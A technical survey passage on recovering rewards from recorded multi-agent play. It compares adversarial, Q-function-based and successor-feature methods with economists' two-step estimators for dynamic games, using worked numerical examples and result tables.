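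The older methods are adversarial. They train one network to distinguish recorded play from the learners' play, and they reward the learners when that network classifies their play as recorded. Newer methods fit a Q-function to the demonstrations and calculate the reward from it. Most evaluations of both kinds measure how well the learners play, which is a poor guide to whether the reward is right.

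### A classifier in place of a reward

Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extended a single-agent method by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon to Markov games. Their algorithm, MAGAIL, repeats three steps:

1. The learners play the game with their current policies.
2. A discriminator, which is a classifier, receives state-action pairs from the recordings and from the learners, and trains to tell them apart. Its output $D$ is the estimated probability that a pair came from the experts.
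3. Each learner updates its policy by reinforcement learning, using a reward that rises with $D$.

With one discriminator per player, the learners and discriminators are solving

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{D_1,\dots,D_n}\ \sum_i\Big(\mathbb E_{\text{experts}}\big[\log D_i(s,a_i)\big]+\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[\log\big(1-D_i(s,a_i)\big)\big]\Big).$$

The algorithm needs live interaction, but it treats the environment as a black box and never asks the experts for new games.

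The analyst can build a reward-structure prior into the discriminator. If the players share a reward, a single discriminator judges their joint behaviour and gives them all the same score. If nothing is known about how the rewards are related, each player gets its own discriminator. If the rewards are opposed, one function serves as player 1's reward and its negative as player 2's. Training then relies on the fact that an equilibrium expert can only gain when a learner replaces the other expert. Write $v$ for player 1's expected total, $E_1$ and $E_2$ for the experts, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for the learners:

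$$v(E_1,\pi_2)\ \ge\ v(E_1,E_2)\ \ge\ v(\pi_1,E_2).$$

The discriminator is trained to assign a high reward when expert 1 plays against a learner and a low reward when a learner plays against expert 2. Since the experts can't play new games, the program pairs recorded expert trajectories with learner trajectories. These pairs leave out how the expert would have reacted to the learner.

Song and colleagues tested MAGAIL on "particle" tasks, in which simulated agents move around a plane with landmarks. In one task, cooperative communication, a speaker who can't move must tell a listener which landmark to approach. With a shared discriminator, the learners reached expert level from 200 demonstrations, while behaviour cloning fell well short even with 400. Separate discriminators did slightly worse on the cooperative tasks.

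The opposed-rewards prior was less clearly useful. In both competitive tasks, it produced the strongest adversaries against a cloned opponent, but separate discriminators produced the strongest players on the other side.

Practicing in the environment during training helped most when the environment changed. In another task, two-legged walkers carry a long plank together. The expert demonstrations used heavy walkers on flat ground, but the learners had to control lighter walkers on bumpy ground. Walkers trained by behavior cloning failed 39.8% of the time, compared with 26.2% for those trained with MAGAIL.

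MAGAIL's theoretical guarantee is narrower than its derivation suggests. The derivation compares the experts with players who deviate one at a time while the other experts keep their policies. Simulating this would require access to the experts' policies, so the algorithm has all the learners play together. The proof also assumes that the recovered rewards give the game a unique solution, an assumption that often fails in general-sum games. If every network reaches its optimum, the learners visit each state-action pair as often as the experts did, but this doesn't limit how much a new opponent could gain against them.

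Separate discriminators can also miss coordination. Suppose two experts both choose action 1 in half of their games and both choose action 2 in the other half. Two learners who each choose independently, taking either action half the time, match each expert's action frequencies but choose different actions from each other in half of their games. Neither discriminator can detect this in a one-shot game, though in a longer game the states that follow a mismatch could reveal it.

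### Why the final discriminator is useless as a reward

Suppose the experts go left 80% of the time in some state, the learner goes left 50% of the time, and both visit the state equally often. For each action, the best possible discriminator divides the experts' frequency by the sum of the two frequencies. It outputs $0.8/(0.8+0.5)=0.62$ for left and $0.2/(0.2+0.5)=0.29$ for right, so the learner earns more by going left. If the learner overshoots to 90%, the outputs become 0.47 and 0.67, and it earns more by going right. At 80%, both outputs are 0.5.

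The discriminator's output $D$ therefore guides the learner's changes but doesn't measure what the experts want. Once imitation succeeds, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, and a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. In a cooperative task, Yu and colleagues found that the correlation between MAGAIL's output and the true reward started high and fell sharply during training.

None of this matters if the goal is only realistic behaviour. *DecompGAIL* (2025), a method for simulating traffic, still uses discriminators for individual drivers and trains the drivers on the reward $-\log(1-D)$.

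### An equilibrium built from revisions

Yu and colleagues designed their 2019 method, MA-AIRL, to recover a usable reward. It models noisy play with the *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium* (LSBRE), which allows for imperfect experts and gives an explicit probability for each player's action.

In a one-shot game, imagine that the players revise their actions in turn. Each looks at the others' current actions and draws a new action of its own with probability

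$$P(a_i\mid\mathbf a_{-i})=\frac{\exp\big(R_i(a_i,\mathbf a_{-i})/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\big(R_i(a_i',\mathbf a_{-i})/\lambda\big)}.$$

After many rounds, the joint action settles into a stable distribution, the LSBRE. In a Markov game, the same process runs at every time step, from last to first, with Q-values in place of rewards. Yu and colleagues set $\lambda=1$.

In an LSBRE, players respond to the others' actual actions, so their choices become correlated, whereas in a QRE they respond to how the others behave on average. If two players both earn 1.39 for matching, an LSBRE at $\lambda=1$ gives each matching pair of actions probability 0.4 and each mismatched pair 0.1, as if a softmax controller had chosen for both. This correlation is plausible for players who can adjust to each other before acting, but not for players who choose simultaneously.

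When the players' interests conflict, the outcome depends on the order in which they revise. In matching pennies at $\lambda=1$, the last player to revise gets its preferred outcome 88% of the time, so the coins match in 88% of games if player 1 revises last and in 12% if player 2 does.

### Pseudo-likelihood

The natural way to fit rewards is to maximise the probability of the recorded joint actions, but the LSBRE has no general formula for that probability. Yu and colleagues replace it with a pseudo-likelihood, the product of each player's probability given what the others did:

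$$\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid\mathbf a_{-i},s).$$

Each factor requires a sum over only one player's actions, so ten players with five actions each require 50 terms in total instead of almost ten million.

Their theorem states that, with enough data, maximising the pseudo-likelihood gives the same answer as maximising the full likelihood. This requires the softmax rules to be the true conditional probabilities of the joint distribution, which they are in a one-shot game with a shared reward but not in matching pennies. If player 2 revises last in matching pennies, the coins match only 12% of the time, and maximising the pseudo-likelihood wrongly suggests that player 1 wants to *mismatch*. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can be incompatible, but cite work on statistical networks in which the discrepancy is small when the rules come from a large data set. That work is little help here,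 because the error reverses the sign of player 1's reward.

### Putting the policy inside the discriminator

The pseudo-likelihood removes the sum over joint actions, but each player's factor still involves a sum over all possible trajectories. MA-AIRL estimates that sum by sampling games from the learners' policies $q_i$, which again leads to adversarial training. This time the discriminator has a prescribed form:

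$$D_i=\frac{\exp f_i(s,a_i,s')}{\exp f_i(s,a_i,s')+q_i(a_i\mid s)}.$$

$q_i$ is already known, so only $f_i$ has to be learned. When the learners match the experts, $D_i$ is 0.5 everywhere, as before, but now this means $f_i=\log q_i(a_i\mid s)$. In the left-right example, $f$ ends at $\log 0.8=-0.22$ for left and $\log 0.2=-1.61$ for right. The difference of 1.39 is the difference in Q-values for a softmax player at $\lambda=1$, and it remains after training ends.

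This result doesn't depend on the other players' actions, because $q_i$ depends only on the state. So although the theory is about LSBRE, the algorithm computes the same quantity as the QRE formula, which is the player's Q-value, averaged over the others' actions, minus the value of the state. The algorithm therefore avoids the sign error in matching pennies, but the pseudo-likelihood theorem doesn't apply to it directly. It also can't distinguish a player's reward against one opposing action from its reward against another unless the state reflects the difference.

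### When the split removes the dynamics

The function $f_i$ still includes the value of future states, so it depends on the environment in which the experts played. In the earlier single-agent example, left leads to a less valuable state than right, so its immediate reward must be 2.29 higher than right's, although its $f$ is only 1.39 higher. If the environment changed so that both directions led to the same state, the expert would go left 91% of the time, but an agent that treated $f$ as the reward would still go left only 80% of the time.

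MA-AIRL therefore splits $f$ into a reward term $g$ and a potential-shaping term built from a second network $h$:

$$f_i(s,a_i,s')=g_i(s,a_i)+\gamma h_i(s')-h_i(s).$$

The hope is that $h$ will learn the value function and leave the pure reward in $g$. The idea comes from single-agent work by Fu, Luo and Levine, and it works there if three conditions hold: the true reward and $g$ depend on the state alone, the state and action fully determine the next state, and enough states can follow from common predecessors. To see why, compare the fitted terms with the true reward $R$ and value $V$. Both must give the same total for every possible transition, so

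$$g(s)-R(s)=\big[h(s)-V(s)\big]-\gamma\big[h(s')-V(s')\big].$$

The left side doesn't depend on $s'$, so the error in $h$ must be the same for every state that can follow $s$. If the states are well enough connected, the error is the same everywhere, and $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant.

MA-AIRL doesn't meet these conditions because its $g$ takes the player's action as an input. The network can therefore fit the data perfectly with $h$ equal to zero and all of $f$ in $g$, in which case the learned reward still depends on the game's dynamics.

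Other players create a further obstacle because the next state looks random to player 1 whenever player 2 randomises, even if the rules of the game are deterministic. Suppose player 2's choice leads to a state worth either 0 or 10. With the true value function in $h$ and $\gamma=0.9$, $f$ would differ by 9 between the two outcomes. But the best $f$ is the logarithm of player 1's own action probability, which is the same in both cases, so the true reward and value function don't give the best discriminator. The split is guaranteed to remove the dynamics only when the three conditions hold from each player's own point of view, which usually requires the other players to be predictable.

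### How well did MA-AIRL recover rewards?

Yu and colleagues compared MA-AIRL with MAGAIL on three particle tasks, using 200 recorded games of 50 steps each. In cooperative navigation, where three agents must cover three landmarks, the experts' average return was −43.2, compared with −47.5 for MA-AIRL, −52.8 for MAGAIL and −391.3 for random play. In cooperative communication, both methods nearly matched the experts.

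In competitive keep-away, one agent tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to stop it. The table shows how strongly the learned rewards correlated with the true ones. Linear correlation measures how closely the two fit a straight line, while rank correlation measures only how well their orderings agree.

| Keep-away | MAGAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Linear correlation, agent | 0.50 | 0.72 |
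| Linear correlation, adversary | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation, agent | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Rank correlation, adversary | 0.65 | 0.91 |

In the cooperative tasks, MAGAIL's linear correlations were 0.56 and 0.61, and Yu and colleagues report much higher ones for MA-AIRL. The rewards learned separately for each cooperating agent were also similar, although the algorithm had no information that the agents shared a goal.

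These results show that MA-AIRL's reward stays informative while MAGAIL's becomes less so, but not that MA-AIRL successfully separated the reward from the shaping terms. Yu and colleagues compared total returns for each trajectory, and shaping terms mostly cancel in those totals, so a learned reward that still depended heavily on the environment's dynamics could score well. They also didn't test the learned rewards in an environment with different transitions.

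MA-AIRL needs live interaction throughout, because the learners must play new games after every update. *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* (2020) introduced another adversarial method, designed to handle more agents. Both now serve mainly as points of comparison for methods that avoid adversarial training.

### Reading the reward off a Q-function

A soft Q-function is one that includes the future entropy bonuses of the maximum-entropy model. With $\lambda=1$, it determines the softmax policy $\pi$ and the value $V$, and therefore also the reward:

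$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\big].$$

IQ-Learn, a single-agent method that Garg and colleagues published in 2021, uses this to replace the contest between two networks with a search for one function:

$$\max_Q\ \ \mathbb E_{\text{experts}}\big[\phi\big(R(s,a)\big)\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

Suppose for now that $\phi(x)=x$. The first term then favours high rewards for the experts' actions, and the second penalises a high value for the starting state $s_0$, so raising the value of every action does not improve the objective.

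With $\phi(x)=x$, the method is equivalent to behaviour cloning. For any policy, $(1-\gamma)\mathbb E[V(s_0)]$ equals the average of $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ over that policy's discounted play. If we use the experts' own play for this average, the future values cancel and the objective becomes

$$\mathbb E_{\text{experts}}\big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\big]=\mathbb E_{\text{experts}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

This is the likelihood of the experts' actions, and it is the same for every choice of $V$. The data therefore leave one number per state undetermined, as Cao and colleagues' theorem implies. In practice $\phi$ includes a penalty, such as $\phi(x)=x-x^2/4$, which peaks at $x=2$, so raising an expert's reward above 2 doesn't improve the objective. The penalty selects one of the many rewards that fit the data, but that choice isn't evidence about what the experts want.

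### Factorised Q-functions for teams

*Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2023) applies this idea to teams whose members each see only part of the state. Its method, MIFQ, gives each agent its own Q-function $Q_i(o_i,a_i)$, where $o_i$ is the agent's observation and $a_i$ its action, and uses that function to calculate a local value and a local reward. One mixing network combines the local values into a team value, and another combines the local rewards. Other networks set the mixing weights from the full state, which is available only during training. After training, each agent uses its own Q-function to choose actions.

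Bui and colleagues prove that the objective is convex in the local Q-values if the mixing networks are convex and never decrease when an input rises. Non-negative weights and a suitable activation function ensure both properties. A convex problem has no bad local optima, though it can have many equally good solutions. The guarantee covers the Q-values but not the weights of the neural networks that produce them. The program also estimates the starting-state term from $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ on stored games, and subtracting the convex term $\gamma V(s')$ can destroy the convexity unless those games exactly represent some policy's play.

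The tests used the second version of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of units fights a built-in computer opponent from random starting positions. Each method learned from 4,096 expert trajectories. The table gives win rates in per cent for the game's three races, in the order Protoss, Terran, Zerg.

| Method | Five against five | Ten against ten |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 87, 82, 74 | 90, 82, 76 |
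| MIFQ | 63, 58, 49 | 62, 54, 51 |
| IQ-Learn, values added together | 37, 29, 21 | 38, 33, 16 |
| IQ-Learn, each agent separately | 25, 22, 17 | 16, 15, 16 |
| MAGAIL | 41, 13, 19 | 30, 1, 33 |
| Behaviour cloning | 20, 13, 10 | 5, 5, 5 |

MIFQ won far more often than its rivals but much less often than the experts. The gap between the two IQ-Learn versions is odd, because Bui and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of the agents' values leads to the same solution as training each agent separately. The penalty $\phi$, which the proof leaves out, may explain the difference, since it acts on the team's total reward in one version and on each agent's reward in the other.

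On a communication task like the one Song and colleagues used, the MAGAIL baseline scored −136.5, against −28.6 for behaviour cloning and −19.7 for the experts. But Song and colleagues, and later Yu and colleagues, had found MAGAIL close to expert level on such a task. Results for a baseline depend heavily on who implements and tunes it, so these rankings deserve some scepticism.

MIFQ was also never tested as a way to recover rewards. Bui and colleagues report win rates and scores but don't compare the learned reward with the true one. The formula that links reward to Q holds for each agent separately, but with nonlinear mixing it is not guaranteed to hold for the team. MIFQ also needs live interaction, because it keeps playing new games during training and adding them to the stored ones.

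### Marginal Q-functions for general-sum games

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, extended IQ-Learn to players with different rewards. Their method is called MAMQL. A player who acts simultaneously with the others can't condition its choice on their actions, so MAMQL learns a Q-function that averages over them:

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb E_{\mathbf a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[Q_i(s,a_i,\mathbf a_{-i})\big].$$

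While the other agents' policies stay fixed, agent $i$ faces a single-agent problem, so IQ-Learn applies. The agent's reward is then $\bar Q_i$ minus the discounted expected value of the next state.

The result is a reward averaged over the other players' actions, as theory predicts for noisy play. Haynam and colleagues then fit a full reward $R_i(s,\mathbf a)$ that matches this average. Many rewards match it, so the method uses a penalty term to select one. In the earlier coordination game, for example, the true reward and the altered one that makes players want to mismatch both give action 1 an average advantage of 0.6.

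The MAMQL experiments used three environments. In Gems, two players on a grid collect gems of their own colour for 1 point each, or purple gems for 6 if both players stand on purple gems at the same time. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup. In Highway, four cars drive through a crossing, earning 2 points for arriving and losing 4 in a collision. The table shows average returns, which are per player in Gems.

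| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn with joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn, each player separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Behaviour cloning | 4.45 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

The joint-action version differs from MAMQL mainly in giving the Q-function the other players' actual actions instead of averaging over them, so MAMQL's better results support averaging. In Gems, the joint-action version's players chased only purple gems, while MAMQL's players also picked up their own gems on the way. MAMQL converged after 4,000 to 13,000 games, compared with 31,000 to 45,000 for the joint-action version.

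Haynam and colleagues also report that the mean squared error of MAMQL's rewards was 3 to 300 times lower than the baselines'. This error depends on the scale and shaping of the rewards, which the demonstrations don't determine, so a method can score well partly because its penalty happens to suit the task.

The objective allows learning from recordings alone, but Haynam and colleagues used live games because those gave better results. The single-agent guarantee assumes that the other players' policies stay fixed, but in MAMQL all the policies change during training, and no theorem covers the combined process.

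### Cooperative learning from recordings

Live interaction is impossible when no simulator exists, as with animals, and unsafe in some other settings. *Multi-Agent Imitation by Learning and Sampling from Factorized Soft Q-Function* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) presents another extension of IQ-Learn that works with live interaction (online) or without it (offline). The method outperformed its baselines on StarCraft, particle tasks and simulated robots with several controllers. Like MIFQ, it is mainly an imitation method.

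*MisoDICE* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) considers a harder case, in which the recordings mix good and bad teams without labels. A language model first picks the better trajectory in each pair. A preference-learning method uses these choices to learn a soft Q-function, then calculates each reward as Q minus the discounted value of the next state. The program ranks the trajectories by their total recovered reward and treats the top ones as expert play.

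The next stage learns policies from the sorted recordings. It uses the team reward

$$r(s,\mathbf a)=\log\frac{\rho_E(s,\mathbf a)}{\rho_U(s,\mathbf a)},$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_U$ are the frequencies of a state and joint action in the selected trajectories and in the full data set. A discriminator estimates the ratio. Unlike MAGAIL's, it doesn't fade to a constant, because neither data set changes during training.

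The reward still depends on the full data set. Suppose the selected teams go left 80% of the time and the full data set is evenly split between left and right. Left is then worth 1.39 more than right. If the full data set goes left 60% of the time, the difference shrinks to 0.98, although the experts haven't changed. The reward is fine for steering learners away from bad recorded play, but it doesn't measure how much the experts value each action.

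MisoDICE requires a linear mixing network for convexity, which is a stricter condition than MIFQ's. Its objective includes the discounted next team value minus the current team value, so a nonlinear mixing network would appear with both a positive and a negative sign.

Bui and colleagues tested MisoDICE on 19 StarCraft tasks, with 200 expert and 1,000 poor trajectories in each data set. It had the best average return on 18 tasks and tied on the other, but it led the closest rival by less than one point on 15 of them, where returns were mostly between 5 and 14. It generally did best when the program selected about 200 trajectories as expert play, which was the true number, but an analyst with unlabelled recordings wouldn't know that. The language model gave no useful judgements for simulated robots, so a hand-written rule had to replace it there.

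### Separate rewards from recordings

*MA-UITD*, from October 2026, learns a reward for each player without any live interaction and allows continuous actions. It assumes that rewards depend only on the state the players arrive in:

$$r_i(s')=\Phi(s')^\top w_i.$$

A neural network learns features $\Phi$ that all players share, and each player $i$ has its own weights $w_i$. Another network predicts the discounted sum of future features after player $i$ takes an action, averaged over the other players' actions. These sums, $\Psi_i(s,a_i)$, are the player's "successor features", and multiplying them by $w_i$ gives the player's Q-value.

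Training alternates between two goals. One is that each recorded action should have a higher Q-value than the alternatives. With continuous actions the program can't compare against every alternative, so it draws a sample of them. The other is that the totals should agree with the next recorded step:

$$\Psi_i(s_t,a_{i,t})\approx\Phi(s_{t+1})+\gamma\,\Psi_i(s_{t+1},a_{i,t+1}).$$

Each recorded next state reflects both the dynamics and the other players' actions, so averaging over many records removes the need for $P$ or a separate model of the opponents.

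The assumption about arrival states also removes much of the shaping ambiguity, because a shaping term depends on both the state the players leave and the one they reach. However, *MA-UITD* is meant to recover only a reward that is compatible with the recordings, not the unique true one.

The comparison below covers two particle tasks and a version of Gems. In Simple Spread, two agents cover two landmarks. In Simple Push, an adversary tries to keep a "good" agent from its target. Each cell shows the average return, then the linear correlation between the learned and true rewards.

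| Task | Experts' return | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | −21.6 | −22.1, 0.64 | −28.1, −0.14 | −21.8, 0.94 |
| Simple Push, good agent | −7.23 | −7.89, 0.58 | −7.44, 0.00 | −7.32, 0.85 |
| Simple Push, adversary | 0.72 | −0.04, 0.18 | 0.47, 0.08 | 0.59, 0.56 |
| Gems | 3.58 | 0.52, 0.23 | 2.59, 0.14 | 2.95, 0.71 |

In Simple Push, MAMQL's good agent played almost as well as the expert, although its learned reward had no correlation with the true one. In Gems, the demonstrations were an equal mix of cooperative and competitive play. MAMQL reproduced that mix well, collecting purple gems 51% of the time, yet its reward correlation was only 0.14. MA-AIRL never collected a purple gem, but its reward was slightly more accurate. A method can evidently imitate behaviour well and still learn an inaccurate reward, as the equivalence between IQ-Learn and behaviour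 cloning suggests.

MA-UITD's high correlations are partly due to its priors. In Simple Spread, its reward network receives only the distances from agents to landmarks and to each other, the quantities that matter in this task. The other methods had the same information, but their rewards can also depend on actions, which allows more shaping.

With continuous actions, the linear correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.83, and the rank correlations from 0.29 to 0.40. In Gems, the learners' average reward was 3.98, higher than the experts' 3.34. A purple gem gives a reward of 6 and the others give 1, so the learners probably got more reward by cooperating more often than the experts did, rather than imitating them accurately.

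The method is intended for animals, whose true rewards nobody knows. In one experiment, pairs of mice had to go to the same reward zone to earn a reward, and over time one mouse became the leader and the other the follower. The leaders' inferred reward depended mostly on their own position, while the followers' rose strongly when the two animals were close together. At a short distance, the difference between the roles was statistically significant across five pairs ($P=0.026$).

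This fits the idea that leaders head for places and followers head for leaders. But the analysis modeled the reward as a sum of separate terms for each animal's position and the distance between them. The task rewards the mice for being in the right place together, which such a sum can't express exactly. A follower that cares only about the task's reward could therefore look like one that enjoys company. The recordings also contain little evidence about places the mice rarely visited, so the inferred reward there depends mainly on the network and its penalties.

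## What can be estimated when the transition probabilities are unknown?

An analyst can estimate the transition probabilities $P$ from recorded play and then apply a method that needs them, instead of replacing $P$ with sampled next states. Economists often take this two-step approach because they want to learn firms' costs from market records and can't experiment on whole industries. Liao and colleagues estimate $P$ with ridge regression.

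Three problems make the recovered reward unreliable, and they are easy to confuse because they share this effect. The statistical problem is that some states and joint actions are rare, so estimates for them are noisy until more data arrive. The computational problem is that finding a game's equilibria can take too long, however much data the analyst has. The identification problem is that several rewards can fit equally well, even with unlimited data and computing power.

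### How an error in the dynamics reaches the reward

Suppose a market is either busy or quiet. A busy market is worth 10 to a firm, and a quiet one stays quiet forever and is worth 0. In the busy state the firm always advertises, which has a Q-value of exactly 10 and keeps the market busy with probability 0.8. At $\gamma=0.9$, the immediate reward for advertising is

$$R=Q-\gamma PV=10-0.9\,(0.8\times10+0.2\times0)=2.8.$$

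An analyst who estimates the probability as 0.7 gets 3.7 instead, an error of about a third, even though the Q-value is exact. The error in the reward is the error in the probability times $\gamma$ times the difference in value between the two states.

An estimated transition probability is typically off by 0.1 after 16 recorded transitions, and reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 1,600. In a game, these transitions must all come from the same state and joint action. If two players each take a particular action on 5% of visits to a state, the pair of actions occurs once in 400 visits, so collecting 1,600 examples takes about 640,000 visits.

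More data can't help with actions that the players never take. Let $p$ be the probability that the market stays busy if the firm stops advertising. The Nash condition requires

$$R(\text{busy},\text{stop})\le 10-9p.$$

The firm never stops, so the records contain no information about $p$, and the upper limit on this reward could be anything from 1 to 10. When two players have five actions each and play pure strategies, the Nash conditions in each state involve eight joint actions in which one player deviates, and the records don't show the transitions for any of them.

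### Private shocks and two-step estimation

Economists usually avoid this gap by assuming that each firm receives private shocks. For example, a shop owner may know the cost of this year's repairs before choosing, while rivals and the analyst don't. Owners in the same observed situation therefore choose differently, and if the shocks can be arbitrarily large, every action has positive probability.

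If the shocks follow an extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities are a softmax, and the equilibrium has the same form as a QRE with $\lambda$ as the spread of the shocks. The interpretation differs because these firms respond correctly to information that the analyst lacks, rather than making mistakes.

It is hard to estimate payoffs by guessing them, solving the game and comparing the solution with the data. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007) explain why in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*. In their simulated example with five firms and 160 states, a single equilibrium consists of 800 probabilities. The game can also have several equilibria for each guess, and the analyst would have to find them all. They mention a game with only two firms that has at least five equilibria.

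Two-step methods avoid solving the game. In equilibrium, firms have correct beliefs about their rivals, so the analyst can use the rivals' observed behaviour in place of those beliefs:

1. Estimate the policies and transition probabilities from the data.
2. Find payoffs that make each firm's policy optimal, given the estimated policies of the others.

Aguirregabiria and Mira use maximum likelihood for step 2. If profits are linear in the unknown parameters, expected future profits are too, and step 2 is little harder than an ordinary regression for yes-or-no choices. In a 2008 paper, Martin Pesendorfer and Philipp Schmidt-Dengler instead minimise a weighted distance between the predicted and observed choice probabilities.

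The weights affect the precision of the estimates. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, explains that two-step maximum likelihood doesn't use the data fully in games, while Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler's best weights do. In a single-agent problem, a small error in the agent's estimated policy hardly changes its estimated value, because the policy is already optimal. In a game, a firm's value also depends on its rivals' policies, which don't maximise that value, so errors in estimating them matter more.

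### Forward simulation

Bajari, Benkard and Levin (2007), in *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition*, calculate future profits by simulation:

1. Start in some state and draw a private shock for each firm.
2. Use the estimated policies to choose the firms' actions, and record their profits.
3. Draw the next state from the estimated transition probabilities.
4. Repeat until discounting makes later profits negligible, then average over many such runs.

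They repeat this with one firm following a different policy while its rivals keep theirs. The true payoffs must make the observed policy at least as profitable as every alternative.

Suppose that, under its observed policy, a shop earns 30 in discounted revenue and stays open for 8 discounted years. If it closed sooner, it would earn 26 over 6.5 years, and if it closed later, 32 over 9 years. With a yearly fixed cost $f$ and no other differences, the observed policy is best only if

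$$30-8f\ge26-6.5f\quad\text{and}\quad30-8f\ge32-9f,$$

so $f$ lies between 2 and 2.67. The simulation has to run only once for each policy, because the revenues and years don't depend on $f$. Bajari and colleagues choose the parameters that violate such inequalities least, and report a range when the data don't single out one value.

The method also handles continuous choices, such as how much to invest. If a more favourable shock always leads to more investment, a firm at the 90th percentile of investment must have had a shock at the 90th percentile.

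Private shocks don't guarantee that every *state* occurs. Bajari and colleagues give the example of a punishment, such as a price war, that firms never trigger, so the analyst may be unable to learn its payoffs from the records. The analyst can extrapolate the policies to such states or leave out the equilibrium conditions for those states.

### When the first step is poor

Aguirregabiria and Mira tested their estimator on simulated data from 400 markets, which gave an average of 2.5 observations for each of the 160 states. Most of the estimated choice probabilities were therefore exactly 0 or 1. The table gives average estimates over 1,000 data sets in one of their experiments, where all three true values are 1.

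| First-step policies | Effect of market size | Entry cost | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| True policies | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Observed frequencies | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Observed frequencies, then iteration | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

With observed frequencies, the method underestimated the effect of competition by about 90%. Iteration removed most of this bias. Each round uses the estimated payoffs to predict new choice probabilities, then re-estimates the payoffs from those, until neither changes. Starting with a smooth model of the policies worked nearly as well in this experiment.

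The iteration always converged in Aguirregabiria and Mira's simulations, but the test was favourable because they had computed the simulated equilibria by repeated best responses, so their data came only from equilibria that this process can reach. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2010), in a comment on *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, point out that repeated best responses have difficulty reaching some equilibria. In the matching game at $\lambda\approx0.43$, for example, if both players start by choosing action 1 with probability 0.51, repeated best responses move them towards 0.80, away from the equilibrium at 0.50. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists a newer sequential estimator by Dearing and Blevins (2025) that does converge.

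### One equilibrium in the data

Both two-step papers assume that players in all the pooled markets play the same equilibrium. Suppose players use the matching game's 80% equilibrium in half the markets and its 20% equilibrium in the other half. In the pooled data, each player chooses each action half the time, which fits any value for matching, as in the shared-reward example.

In the pooled data, the players match in 68% of markets, while independent players with these frequencies would match in only 50%. This correlation may mean that players use different equilibria in different markets, but hidden differences between markets can also produce it. Aguirregabiria and Mira let the equilibrium vary across types of market, including types that the analyst can't observe, if the analyst knows how many types exist and the data can separate them.

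The assumption is harmless if the game has only one equilibrium. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) derives what it describes as the first explicit conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium in continuous-time games, where firms don't all move at once. One of its results covers any finite number of players with two actions each. Other researchers don't assume equilibrium at all. For example, the 2026 survey describes a method by Lomys and Magnolfi for players who follow learning rules that minimise regret.

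### Fixing one payoff

Even perfect estimates of the policies and $P$ leave one free number per state, as in the single-agent problem. Economists usually remove this freedom by assuming that they know the payoff of one action, such as staying out of the market. If staying out pays zero, the QRE formula for that action becomes

$$V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P^\nu(s'\mid s,\text{out})\,V(s')-\lambda\log\mu(\text{out}\mid s).$$

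This gives one equation per state, and the equations have exactly one solution, which determines the value function. We can then compute the rewards of the other actions, averaged over the rivals' play.

The normalisation can distort the results, because a firm that closes may recover money by selling its equipment. Suppose entry costs 50, the equipment sells for 20 on exit, and the yearly fixed cost is 9. At $\gamma=0.95$, an analyst who assumes an exit value of zero will estimate an entry cost of 30 and a fixed cost of 10. Both sets of values imply the same behaviour. The extra 1 in the fixed cost is the yearly cost of tying up 20 in equipment, $(1-\gamma)\times20$, so the two sets would give different predictions at a different discount factor.

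### Exclusion restrictions

The analyst still knows only a firm's reward averaged over its rivals' actions. To recover the reward for each combination of those actions, economists look for an exclusion restriction, meaning a state variable that changes a rival's behaviour without directly changing the firm's payoff.

Whether the rival was open last year is a common choice. An established rival has already paid its entry cost, so it is more likely to open this year, but its history doesn't affect the firm's profit once we know whether it is open now. Suppose an established rival opens 90% of the time and a new one 20%. Let $D$ be the firm's profit with a competitor and $M$ its profit alone. If its average profits in the two situations are 1.4 and 4.2, then

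$$0.9D+0.1M=1.4,\qquad0.2D+0.8M=4.2,$$

and the only solution is $D=1$ and $M=5$. Without the exclusion restriction, $D$ and $M$ could differ between the two situations, leaving four unknowns and two equations.

According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler's 2008 result combines this restriction with one known payoff and a known discount factor. Each firm's own state must also take at least as many values as the firm has actions, and a rank condition must hold. The 2025 paper adds restrictions that can help identify the discount factor as well. One example is that profit depends on how many rivals are open, not on which ones.

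In discrete time, the number of restrictions needed grows exponentially with the number of players. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025) shows that continuous-time models avoid this growth.

### Shops in Chile

Aguirregabiria and Mira applied their method to tax records from 189 small Chilean markets between 1994 and 1999. They estimated a separate model for each of five kinds of shop, with a discount factor of 0.95. A shop's profit depends on the logarithm of the local population, the number of competitors, a fixed cost, an entry cost, a hidden market quality and a private shock.

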